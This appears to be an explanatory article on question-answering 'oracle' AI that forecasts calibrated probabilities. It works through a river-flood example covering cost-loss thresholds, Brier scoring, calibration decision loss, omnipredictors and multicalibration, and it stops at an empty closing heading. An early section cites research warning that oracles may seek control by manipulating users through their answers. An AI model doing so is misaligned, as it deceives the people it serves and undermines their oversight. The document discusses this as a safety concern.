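# Loss-agnostic prediction: question-answering AI that forecasts and leaves the decision to the person who asks

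## Question-answering AI, forecasts and the losses of those who use them

Loss-agnostic prediction is an approach to building question-answering AI in which the system reports how likely various outcomes are, without any information about what the person asking stands to lose. That person then weighs the probabilities against their own stakes and decides what to do. The approach combines an older proposal in AI safety, to build powerful systems that only answer questions, with the established practice in weather forecasting of issuing probabilities that very different users can act on.

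### Oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* entry, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level. A system well beyond that level would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Making such systems safe in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at the narrower problem of oracles. An oracle cannot move money or open a floodgate itself, so its answers affect the world only through a person who reads them and may ignore them.

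They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) said more bluntly in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers. The case for oracles was always that they compared well with the alternatives. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom granted that an unwise person might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but presumed that the same person would otherwise build an unsafe world-transforming AI directly. A wise person could use early answers to make the later steps safer.

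Restricting an AI to answering questions does not settle whether it should forecast or recommend actions. It could be asked "How likely is the river to flood?" or "What should I do about the river?" An oracle that answers the second question chooses an action on someone's behalf, even if it does not carry the action out. The person or body that puts the question, here called the asker, can refuse the advice but cannot see what the oracle assumed about their stakes.

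### One river, two askers

Suppose that each week an oracle gives the probability p that a certain river floods. The outcome, y, is 1 if the river floods and 0 if it does not. The core of such an oracle is a predictor, a function that takes the known facts of a case (rainfall, soil moisture, the level upstream) and returns a probability for the outcome.

A loss measures how bad an action is for a given asker once the outcome is known. Suppose a farmer keeps livestock on low ground by a river. Moving the animals has a loss of 1, and leaving them there has a loss of 10 if the river floods. For a festival organiser with a site on the same bank, cancelling has a loss of 6, and going ahead has a loss of 10 if the river floods.

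| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer moves livestock | 1 | 1 |
| Farmer leaves livestock | 10 | 0 |
| Organiser cancels | 6 | 6 |
| Organiser goes ahead | 10 | 0 |

The best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss if the asker takes the forecast as the true probability. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe this as trusting the prediction. Computing the best response is called post-processing, and in this example it takes one line of algebra. Let C be the cost of protecting oneself and L the loss that a flood inflicts on someone unprotected. Acting costs C whatever the river does. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is pL. Acting is better when

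C < pL, that is, when p > C/L.

The farmer should therefore act when p exceeds 1/10 = 0.1, and the organiser when p exceeds 6/10 = 0.6. At p = 0.3, waiting has an expected loss of 3 for each of them. Acting has a loss of 1 for the farmer and 6 for the organiser, so the farmer is right to act and the organiser is right to go ahead as planned. The organiser is still right if the river floods that week, in the sense that no better choice was available given what anyone knew beforehand.

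Meteorologists have long used this cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Richardson also lists C/L ratios that researchers worked out for real decisions: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Real askers therefore seem to be more like the farmer than the organiser, though Richardson warns that few such studies exist. Flood managers work similarly. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM* (flood incident management), a British technical report, describes a basic method in which staff use judgement and local knowledge to pick a threshold, such as 20, 40 or 60 per cent. In a simplified method, they derive the threshold from the costs and benefits of acting. A detailed method compares the average impact of the forecast water levels with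 the cost of action, which amounts to comparing pL with C across many possible floods.

The rule has carried over unchanged to AI forecasters. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) states it, and *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, applies it to a heatwave. If staging relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm to an unprepared population, the ratio is 0.05, so the relief agency should act even on a small chance of extreme heat.

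The model simplifies by assuming that protection works completely. If the farmer would still lose 2 in a flood after moving the animals, the expected loss is 1 + 2p for acting and 10p for waiting, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The model also assumes that the asker can put a number on every consequence and cares only about the long-run average, two limits that Richardson concedes. The losses need not be money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, include human suffering, provided that someone can in principle put a number on it.

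### Calibration and honest scoring

This algebra doesn't help if the 0.3 is made up. The oracle's forecasts should at least be calibrated, meaning that the river floods in a fraction p of the weeks given probability p. If it floods in 30 of the 100 weeks marked 0.3, those forecasts are calibrated. If it floods in 70 of them, the organiser has been going ahead at an expected loss of 7 when cancelling would have meant a loss of 6. The farmer loses nothing from the error, because he or she acts at both 0.3 and 0.7.

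Calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.05 in 60 of 100 weeks, 0.3 in 30 and 0.7 in the other 10. The expected number of floods is 3 + 9 + 7 = 19. An oracle that reported 0.19 every week would be calibrated, but the farmer would always act on it and the organiser never would.

A proper scoring rule helps here. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. To see why it works, suppose that the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected score is

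q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. Some reasonable-looking scores do not reward honest reporting. Under the plain distance |p − y|, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 0, because the expected score is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe proper rules as encouraging the forecaster to be honest.

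The Brier score also separates the lazy oracle from the informative one. Over the hundred weeks, the constant report of 0.19 has an expected average score of about 0.154, while reporting the true probability (0.05, 0.3 or 0.7) lowers it to about 0.113.

Developers can use such a score to train a machine-learning model as well as to grade it. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the true conditional probability minimises the expected score, so under suitable conditions a model fitted by minimising the average score over past cases should come reasonably close to that probability. The training uses neither the farmer's 1 nor the organiser's 6.

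No forecaster is perfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Palmer and Richardson cite Murphy's 1966 result that the Brier skill score, a rescaled Brier score, equals the average value of the forecast to users whose cost-loss ratios C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most real users have ratios near 0, a high score is only indirect evidence that the forecast is valuable to them.

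### Telling people what to do, and telling them the odds

Now compare three systems that might answer questions about the river over those same hundred weeks, assuming that the organiser has an event planned for each. One system says "evacuate" whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 0.5, a cutoff that some engineer found sensible. Another comes from developers who trained it to minimise the farmer's loss, so it says "move" whenever the probability exceeds 0.1. The last reports the probability and stops there. The expected total losses are these:

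| What the askers have | Farmer | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast; each keeps to their best fixed habit | 100 | 190 |
| "Evacuate" above 0.5; both obey | 130 | 180 |
| "Move", trained on the farmer's loss; both obey | 70 | 270 |
| The probability; each applies their own threshold | 70 | 180 |

The farmer who follows the oracle's "evacuate" instruction does worse than one who ignores the oracle and moves the herd every week. The organiser does well by following the same instruction, but only because no week in the sample happens to have a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. An instruction given without a probability still depends on a threshold, and Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio.

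The system built for the farmer serves the farmer well, but an organiser who obeys it loses 270. The river floods after only 16 of the system's 40 warnings, a rate of 0.4, so an organiser who noticed this would never cancel. The loss would then be 190, the same as with no forecast. The organiser can't tell the weeks with a 0.3 chance of flooding from those with a 0.7 chance, because the system gives the same warning for both.

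Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, make this point about machine learning in general. In one example, an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls evenly between 0.8 and 1. A system that minimises squared error should answer with the mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45, apparently a slip), and one that minimises absolute error should answer with the median, 0.83. Neither number can be worked out from the other. They also give medical examples. For someone who may have an infectious disease, going for a stroll is a different decision from going to work in a nursing home, and no loss written today could include the risks of treatments not yet invented. A model built around one loss would need retraining for each new one.

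Weather services have measured how much benefit users lose when a forecast gives only a yes or no. Richardson found that a single yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the benefit of a perfect forecast. Users below 0.2 or above 0.6, including our farmer at 0.1, did no better than they could have with long-run averages. The probability forecast benefited a much wider range of users. It came from an ensemble, in which forecasters run a model many times and count the share of runs where the event occurs.

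Recent evidence from AI systems mostly agrees. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a yes/no forecast one day ahead had value only for ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, which would exclude the organiser, while an ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The two forecasts came from different systems, so the form of the answer doesn't explain the whole gap. The pattern was less clear for strong winds. The ensemble had the higher peak value and helped users with ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, but the yes/no forecast helped users with slightly higher ratios, from 0.08 to 0.28. Every asker can use a probability, but whether it helps them depends on how well the system forecasts.

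### The design principle

The principle is to build an oracle that reports probabilities without using any asker's loss. Its developers train and test it on how well its probabilities match what happens, and it does not learn or infer what a particular asker wants. The asker supplies the loss, works out the best response and decides whether to take it. A forecast made this way is loss-agnostic if it is meant to be usable under any loss in a stated class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, the abstract of a talk on joint work with Okoroafor and Kim, describes a very similar arrangement, an agent-agnostic "prediction service", and lists model reuse and privacy among its advantages. In the river example, privacy means that the organiser never has to disclose what a cancelled festival costs.

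Computer scientists call a predictor with a formal guarantee of this kind an omnipredictor. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) summarises it as a predictor learned before anybody specifies the loss. The most similar idea in AI safety is Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

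The principle faces three objections. Someone still has to specify which decisions the forecasts should inform. A forecast of when the river will flood helps the farmer, but it also helps anyone else who would profit from knowing, including people who mean harm. And the person who asks must do the remaining work, from putting a number on a loss to acting on the result, and may do it badly.

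## What it means for a forecast to be trustworthy for every loss

An asker who acts on an oracle's probabilities needs them to be trustworthy and informative. They are trustworthy if the asker could not do better by reading 0.3, for example, as some other number. They are informative enough if acting on them is at least as good as following an obvious rule about rainfall or river levels. Computer scientists have defined both requirements precisely, and a forecast can meet either one while failing the other.

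### Why nobody gains by reinterpreting a calibrated forecast

Take all the weeks in which the oracle reports 0.3. If the oracle is calibrated, the river floods in 30 per cent of them, so an asker who takes the same action in every one of those weeks has an average loss of

0.3 × (loss if the river floods) + 0.7 × (loss if it does not).

The asker already minimised this quantity when working out the best response to 0.3, so no other action would have done better over those weeks. The same is true of the weeks marked 0.1 or 0.6. Someone who sees only the forecast cannot tell one 0.3 week from another, so they cannot do better by reinterpreting the numbers than by taking them at face value. The argument does not depend on the size of the losses or the number of possible actions, so it holds for the farmer, the organiser and anyone else.

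Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this guarantee "no regrets" and pair it with "no surprises", meaning that the asker's average loss equals the loss the forecasts led them to expect. Suppose an organiser loses 10 whenever an event floods, and goes ahead in 100 weeks when the forecast probability of a flood is 0.3. They expect to lose 300 in total, and they do lose 300 if 30 of those weeks flood.

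Conversely, every miscalibrated predictor will lead some possible asker to a worse decision. Suppose the river floods in only 5 per cent of the weeks marked 0.3. Every asker whose cost-loss ratio lies between 0.05 and 0.3 will then pay for protection that isn't worth its price. The same problem arises whenever forecast and frequency differ, because some possible asker's threshold lies between them. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, credit Foster and Vohra (1998) with proving that a predictor is calibrated if and only if no decision-maker, whatever the decision, would gain by remapping its forecasts.

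### Calibration decision loss

No real oracle is perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much harm an error does and to whom. Suppose the oracle reports a 0.3 chance of flooding in each of 100 weeks, but only 5 floods occur. The farmer, who acts above 0.1, moves the animals every week and has a total loss of 100, compared with 50 for doing nothing. The organiser goes ahead at 0.3 and would also have gone ahead at the observed rate of 0.05, so the error does the organiser no harm.

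The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between a forecast and how often the event happens when that forecast is given. Here it is 0.25, but neither asker can work out from that how much they would lose by trusting the oracle. Hu and Wu instead measure how much better off an asker with a given decision problem would be, on average, if each forecast were replaced with the true frequency. They define calibration decision loss as the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. They limit payoffs to this range because doubling an asker's stakes would otherwise double the gain.

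Dividing our two askers' losses by 10 puts them on this scale, so the farmer's figure is 0.05 a week and the organiser's is 0. The worst-off asker is someone whose threshold lies just under 0.3, so that the oracle's error is just enough to make them act. For example, a person might lose 1 in a flood without precautions, while with precautions they lose nothing if the flood comes and 3/7 if it does not. At a probability of 0.3, both options have an expected loss of 0.3. If the loss from precautions were slightly smaller, this person would take them every week and lose about 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 if they had waited. The calibration decision loss is the difference, about 0.36, or roughly seven times the farmer's figure.

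Hu and Wu proved that calibration decision loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the error itself. In this example the limits are about 0.06 and 0.5. A small expected calibration error therefore means that no asker with bounded stakes loses much from miscalibration. A large one may still do little harm, because a miscalibrated forecast harms only the askers whose thresholds fall between the forecast and the frequency.

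Very small forecast errors can lead to many bad decisions if they push forecasts across the threshold at which someone acts. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a predictor gives a 50.01 per cent chance of rain on half of the days, and it never rains on those days. On the other half it gives 49.99 per cent, and it always rains. Anyone who takes an umbrella when the chance exceeds 50 per cent will be wrong every day. Yet every forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated one, which would be 50 per cent every day. The predictor is therefore almost perfect by some measures that machine-learning researchers use, such as the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor.

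Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the forecasts. If the noise is spread evenly over one percentage point in either direction, the umbrella-carrier is wrong on 50.5 per cent of days instead of all of them, about the same as with a constant forecast of 50 per cent. They show that, in general, adding noise to forecasts at a distance ε from calibration can give a calibration decision loss of the order of √ε. No method that only reprocesses each forecast can improve on that order in the worst case.

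Gopalan and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on efficient calibration that an auditor cannot, in general, estimate an oracle's calibration decision loss from any finite record of forecasts and outcomes. Roughly, if the oracle reported 0.3127 once and 0.3128 once, the auditor has no frequencies to compare with those numbers. Estimation becomes feasible if the auditor considers only certain reinterpretations of the forecasts, such as those that preserve order, so that a higher forecast never comes to mean a lower chance. But this restriction can hide harm. In the umbrella example, reversing the order of the two forecasts would make the umbrella-carrier right every day, while the best order-preserving reinterpretation makes them right on only half of the days. The paper also gives efficient methods for families of reinterpretations that allow a limited number of reversals. *Testable and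 Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) pursues measures that limit the harm to any decision-maker and that auditors can still estimate from a small sample.

### Forecasting for an unknown agent

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) showed that training the oracle to get a good Brier score is not enough to avoid these complications. To adapt the paper's example to our river, suppose that it floods in 50 of 100 weeks. Each week the oracle reports either 0 or 1, and it is right 80 per cent of the time, in flood weeks and dry weeks alike. Its average Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 of an oracle that reports 0.5 every week. The farmer loses 50 by moving the animals in the 50 weeks marked 1, and another 100 from the 10 floods in the weeks marked 0, for a total of 150. Moving the herd every week would lose only 100.

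Choosing a different score would not solve the problem. For any single bounded proper scoring rule, some forecasts provably do about as well as the long-run average under that rule but leave some other asker substantially worse off.

Their alternative, U-calibration error, is the most that any asker with bounded payoffs would have gained by using the long-run average every week instead of the forecasts. They show that this error is at most four times the total calibration error, so calibration is enough to keep it small. An example from Hu and Wu shows that calibration is not necessary. Suppose an oracle reports 1/4 in 50 weeks without a flood and 3/4 in 50 weeks with one. Every asker does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant forecast of 1/2, so the U-calibration error is zero. The farmer moves the animals in all 100 weeks and loses 100, the same as with the constant forecast.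 A farmer who realised that 1/4 meant "never" would lose only 50.

So U-calibration protects an asker from being worse off than someone who knew only how often the river floods overall. Calibration decision loss uses a more demanding comparison, with someone who knows how often the river floods after each forecast. U-calibration was attractive because a forecaster who faces outcomes one at a time, without assuming any pattern in them, can achieve it faster than ordinary calibration. Hu and Wu have since achieved almost the same speed for calibration decision loss, which removes much of the reason to use the weaker standard.

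Kleinberg and colleagues also help explain why the farmer and the organiser are useful examples. When the outcome is a yes or a no, any bounded decision problem breaks down into simple ones with two actions and a single threshold. Compared with acting on the long-run average, the worst-off of these simple askers loses at least half as much as the worst-off asker of any kind. With more than two outcomes, such as several possible river levels, an oracle can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some askers badly.

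### Trustworthy but uninformative

Now suppose that it rains upstream in 100 of 200 weeks. The probability of a flood is 0.4 in those weeks and 0 in the rest, so the expected number of floods is 40. An oracle that reports 0.2 every week is calibrated, like the earlier one that always reported 0.19. Its calibration decision loss is zero, because someone who sees the same number every week can only take the same action every week. The farmer moves the animals in all 200 weeks and loses 200, while a neighbour who has no oracle and moves the animals only when it rains upstream loses 100.

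A miscalibrated forecast can be better than a calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) asks whether a provider who does not know its users' payoffs should always prefer a calibrated predictor to a miscalibrated one. The river example shows that it should not. An oracle that reports 0.3 when it rains upstream and 0 otherwise understates the risk in the rainy weeks, but the farmer who trusts it loses 100, half as much as with the calibrated constant forecast of 0.2. The constant forecast is not better at any cost-loss ratio.

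The table adds a campsite owner, who loses 3.5 by closing the site and 10 from an unexpected flood, so the threshold is 0.35. The figures are expected losses over the 200 weeks.

| What the oracle reports | Farmer | Campsite owner | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 every week | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.3 with upstream rain, otherwise 0 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 with upstream rain, otherwise 0 | 100 | 350 | 400 |
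| No oracle; best of "always act", "never act" and "act when it rains upstream" | 100 | 350 | 400 |

The organiser does equally well in every row, because the probability never reaches 0.6. The farmer needs an oracle that separates the rainy weeks from the dry ones. The campsite owner needs the same, and also needs the probability for the rainy weeks to be on the correct side of 0.35.

### Omnipredictors

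The last row of the table is the kind of standard that an omnipredictor has to meet. Gopalan and colleagues, who introduced omnipredictors in 2021, built the definition from three ingredients. The loss class is the set of losses that the guarantee covers. The comparison class is a set of decision rules, each of which looks at the facts of a case, x, and picks an action. The error, ε, is the shortfall that the definition tolerates. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the loss class,

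E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε.

Here E is the average over cases, y is the outcome, k turns the forecast into an action, and the minimum is over all rules h in the comparison class. This means an asker who sees only the forecast does at least as well, to within ε, as the best rule in that class for their own loss.

The comparison favors the right side of the inequality, because whoever picks the best rule there knows the loss and may pick a different rule for each one. The developer has to fix the predictor on the left side before learning any asker's loss, and only k may change from one asker to the next.

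The original definition allows k to be any function of the forecast. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version in which k is the best response to the forecast. The stricter version is the relevant one for a question-answering oracle, because under the looser version a farmer might need someone to explain that this oracle's 0.3 calls for the action that normally goes with 0.05.

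The comparison class consists of the three rules in the last row of the table. The constant 0.2 falls short for the farmer by 100 over 200 weeks, so it is an omnipredictor only if ε is at least 0.5 a week. The oracle that reports 0.3 and 0 is an omnipredictor with ε = 0 if the loss class contains only the farmer and the organiser. If the class also includes the campsite owner, ε must be at least 0.25. Whether a predictor qualifies therefore depends on the choice of whose losses to include.

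The true probabilities qualify for every loss class and every comparison class, with ε = 0. The proof in the 2021 paper takes a few lines. Fix one case with facts x, and let q be the true probability of a flood given those facts. Any rule has to choose some action a in this case, and its expected loss is

q × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − q) × ℓ(a, 0).

The best response to q by definition minimizes this quantity, so no rule can do better in this case. Averaging over all cases gives the inequality. The argument holds for any ℓ and any rule.

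In general, nobody can learn the true probabilities from past cases, because the developer sees only whether the river flooded, not how likely it was to flood. An omnipredictor is meant to be a substitute for the true probabilities that is good enough for the stated losses and rules.

The definition also covers trustworthiness. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that a calibrated predictor is a perfect omnipredictor relative to the class of all reinterpretations of its own forecasts. A reinterpretation cannot use any fact the forecast left out, so the constant forecast of 0.2 passes that test. It fails when the comparison class includes "act when it rains upstream", because that rule uses a fact the forecast left out.

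### What the guarantee leaves out

The inequality is about averages over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee a good decision in any particular week. Suppose engineers close an upstream dam for repairs in 10 of the 100 rainy weeks, and a flood is certain in those weeks. The other 90 rainy weeks have 30 floods, so the total is still 40. An oracle that reports 0.4 in all 100 rainy weeks is still calibrated and still matches the best of the three rules for every loss. But an organiser with an event in one of the repair weeks will read 0.4, go ahead and lose 10, when cancelling would have lost only 6.

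The guarantee holds because none of the three rules depends on the dam. If the comparison class also included the rule "cancel when the dam is under repair", the oracle would fall short of that rule for the organiser by 40 over the 200 weeks, or 0.2 a week. An omnipredictor's guarantee covers only the rules that its developers thought to include in the class. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a medical version of the problem. A predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, if there are too few of them to affect the overall figure. Multicalibration addresses such cases by requiring calibration within each of many groups.

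Two calibrated oracles can therefore give different answers to the same question. In a rainy week, one may report 0.2, another 0.4, and one with information about the dam may report 1. Gopalan and Hu note that these answers don't contradict each other, because each predictor averages over a different set of cases. The 0.2 is correct as an average over all weeks, and the 0.4 as an average over rainy weeks. To decide how much weight to give the number, an asker needs to know which weeks the oracle grouped together.

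In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues showed that an omnipredictor can lack accuracy in expectation, even if it has zero error over a very broad class of losses. Accuracy in expectation means that forecasts are right on average, so if the river floods in half of the weeks, they average one half. This is about the least anyone could ask of a forecast, and even a constant forecast of 0.2 achieves it if the river floods in a fifth of the weeks.

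The proof uses the fact that an omnipredictor remains one when its forecasts move closer to the true probabilities, even by different amounts in different cases. An asker with a single threshold takes the wrong action only when that threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. Moving the forecast closer to the true probability can therefore correct some askers' actions, but it cannot make a right action wrong. The paper extends this argument to every loss. But if the developer corrects only the forecasts that were too low and leaves alone those that were too high, the average forecast ends up too high.

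In the paper's example, the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of bits (0s and 1s) are 1, and the comparison class contains only rules that look at one bit. An imaginary river with two upstream gates has the same structure. Each gate is open in a random half of the weeks, independently of the other, and the river floods exactly when one is open and the other is shut. The river floods half of the time whether a given gate is open or shut, so looking at only one gate doesn't help predict floods. An oracle that reports 0.5 every week therefore does as well as any rule that looks at one gate, for every loss. A second oracle correctly reports 1 in the weeks when a flood is coming and 0.5 in the other weeks. It is also an omnipredictor, but its forecasts average 0.75 while the river floods in half of the weeks.

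The same theorem also allows forecasts that understate the loss, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose the oracle reports 0 in the safe weeks and 0.5 in the weeks when a flood is certain. Over 100 weeks with 50 floods, the organiser never sees a number above 0.6 and always goes ahead. The forecasts imply a loss of 250, but the actual loss is 500. The guarantee still holds, because no rule that looks at a single gate would have lost less than 500.

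An organiser who takes 0.5 to be the real chance of a flood, and sets aside money to cover the expected losses, will save half of what is needed. Anyone who adds up the forecasts to estimate the number of floods will get 25 instead of 50. The omniprediction guarantee covers neither use, because it compares the losses from acting on the forecast with the losses from following a rule, and does not require the forecast to match the real chance of a flood. This oracle also fails the test of trustworthiness, because an organiser who kept records would discover that 0.5 meant a certain flood, cancel in those weeks and lose 300.

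The result shows what the definition permits, but existing omnipredictors may well behave better. Casacuberta and colleagues note that most known methods of training them rely on some form of calibration or accuracy within groups, and either one rules out this kind of bias. They also study a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability, which requires the gap in loss between acting on the forecasts and following a rule to be about the same in reality as it would be if the forecasts were true. They prove that, under mild conditions, this property is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with accuracy within groups.

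But they also suggest that methods that rely on the stronger property may be less efficient than they could be, since there are more omnipredictors than predictors with that property. That gives developers a reason to look for more efficient methods, which might produce omnipredictors whose numbers are wrong in this way. People who ask an oracle questions will naturally take its answers as statements about the world, so its developers should require calibration as well as omniprediction, and test for it separately.

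## How one predictor can serve many losses

The true probabilities would serve every asker, but a developer has only past cases to learn from. Training a model for one typical asker and then adjusting its answers for everyone else often fails, because training for one loss can discard information that another asker needs.

### What training for one loss discards

The outcome described earlier has a mean of 0.54, the best answer under squared error, and a median of about 0.83, the best answer under absolute error. Another outcome is always exactly 0.54, so its mean and median are both 0.54. A model trained on squared error answers 0.54 for both outcomes, so someone who sees only its answers cannot tell that their medians differ.

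When the outcome is a yes or a no, the mean is the probability, so a perfect model trained on squared error would serve everyone. But real models can only take certain forms. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this in their 2021 paper with an event whose probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). In our river example, let r be the rainfall upstream and s the spare room in a reservoir, each on a scale from 0.1 to 1, and let the probability of a flood be r/(r + s). Suppose the developer can only fit straight-line rules, which recommend acting if a weighted sum of r and s is positive.

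The farmer should act when r/(r + s) exceeds 0.1, which means when 9r − s is positive. The campsite owner, whose threshold is 0.35, should act when 13r − 7s is positive. If r = 0.25 and s = 0.75 in one week, and r = 0.2 and s = 0.3 in the next, the farmer's score, 9r − s, is 1.5 in both weeks. But the probability of a flood is 0.25 in the first week and 0.4 in the second, so the campsite owner should close only in the second. Recalibrating the farmer's score cannot help the campsite owner, because it replaces 1.5 with the same number in both weeks, so each asker would need a separately trained rule.

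### Multicalibration

The remedy, multicalibration, came from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to stop risk scores from being inaccurate for particular groups. Forecasts must be calibrated within every group in a stated collection. If "weeks with rain upstream" is one of the groups, the river should flood in about 30 per cent of the weeks that have rain upstream and a forecast of 0.3.

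Gopalan and colleagues restate the condition in a form that also covers numerical facts, such as the river level. They sort the cases into cells, so that every case in a cell gets the same forecast, namely the frequency of the event in that cell. For each cell and each function c in the collection, they require

|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. The covariance is the average of c(x) × y minus the product of the two averages. If it is near zero, then c has almost no linear relationship with the outcome among cases with the same forecast. When c marks membership of a group, the covariance is the group's share of the cell multiplied by the difference between the event's frequency in the group and its frequency in the cell.

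In the example of 200 weeks with 40 floods, all in the 100 rainy weeks, the constant forecast of 0.2 puts every week in the same cell. The covariance for "rain upstream" is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1, so the constant forecast fails the test at any tolerance below 0.1. The paper requires the covariance to be small only on average over the cells, because a cell with few cases provides too little data to check.

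### The learning procedure

A developer can reach multicalibration by repeatedly looking for mistakes and fixing them:

1. Start by giving every case the same forecast, the overall frequency of the event.
2. Search for a group in which, at some forecast, the event happens noticeably more or less often than the forecast implies.
3. Change the forecast for those cases to the frequency observed among them.
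4. Recalibrate, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event among all the cases that now share it.
5. Repeat the search, and stop when it finds no error larger than the tolerance.

On the flood data, the search first finds the rainy weeks, where the river floods 40 per cent of the time. The developer raises the forecast for those weeks to 0.4. The dry weeks still have a forecast of 0.2 but no floods, so recalibration lowers that forecast to 0. If the collection has no other groups, the procedure stops.

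Now suppose it also includes the dam-repair weeks from the previous section, 10 rainy weeks in which a flood is certain. They make up 5 per cent of all weeks, and the forecast of 0.4 is too low by 0.6, so the size of the error is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The search would leave their forecast at 0.4 if the tolerance were 0.05, but with a tolerance of 0.02 it would raise their forecast to 1 and lower the forecast for the other rainy weeks to 30/90, or one third. The table shows the average Brier score and each asker's total expected loss.

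| Forecasts | Brier score | Farmer | Campsite owner | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 every week | 0.16 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 in rainy weeks, 0.2 in dry weeks | 0.14 | 200 | 350 | 400 |
| 0.4 in rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks | 0.12 | 100 | 350 | 400 |
| 1 in repair weeks, 1/3 in other rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks | 0.10 | 100 | 335 | 360 |

Nobody told the developer about any asker's losses, but no correction makes any of the three askers worse off, and each eventually gains.

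The falling Brier score also explains why the procedure has to stop. Suppose that the search finds a share m of all cases, with forecast v, in which the event actually happens with frequency v + d. Correcting the forecast reduces the average squared error of those cases by d², so the overall average falls by md². The search only reports errors with m|d| ≥ α. Since m is at most 1,

md² = (m|d|)²/m ≥ α².

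Recalibration can only lower the score further. The procedure starts with a score of at most 0.25, the score of a constant forecast when the event happens half the time, and the score cannot go below 0. The procedure therefore makes at most 1/(4α²) corrections, which is 100 if the tolerance α is 0.05 and 2,500 if it is 0.01. The correction for rainy weeks lowered the score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, as the table shows.

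This argument assumes the developer knows the true frequencies. With real data, repeated splitting would leave cells too small to measure. The algorithm in the 2021 paper therefore merges cells with similar frequencies whenever the number of cells passes a limit. Merging forecasts within λ of each other raises the average squared error by at most λ²/4, so merging does not undo the progress from splitting if λ is small enough.

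The search takes the most computation, since a collection may contain far too many groups to check one at a time. Gopalan and colleagues assume they have a search routine called a weak agnostic learner. If some function in the collection has a large covariance with the outcome, the routine must find one with a noticeable covariance, though not necessarily the largest.

The finished predictor can do better than every rule in the collection. In an example adapted from the paper, a river floods exactly when a gate is open and a pump is off. The gate is open half the time and the pump is off half the time, independently of each other. If each rule in the collection uses only the gate or only the pump, the best rules, such as "expect a flood when the gate is open", are wrong a quarter of the time. The procedure first splits the weeks by the gate, which gives a flood forecast of 0.5 when it is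 open and 0 when it is closed. It then splits the open-gate weeks by the pump, and the resulting forecasts are always right.

But the procedure can improve the forecast only if its search finds something that covaries with the outcome. The river in the previous section floods when exactly one of two gates is open. Neither gate on its own has any covariance with flooding, so the search finds nothing and the forecast stays at 0.5 every week.

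### From multicalibration to omniprediction

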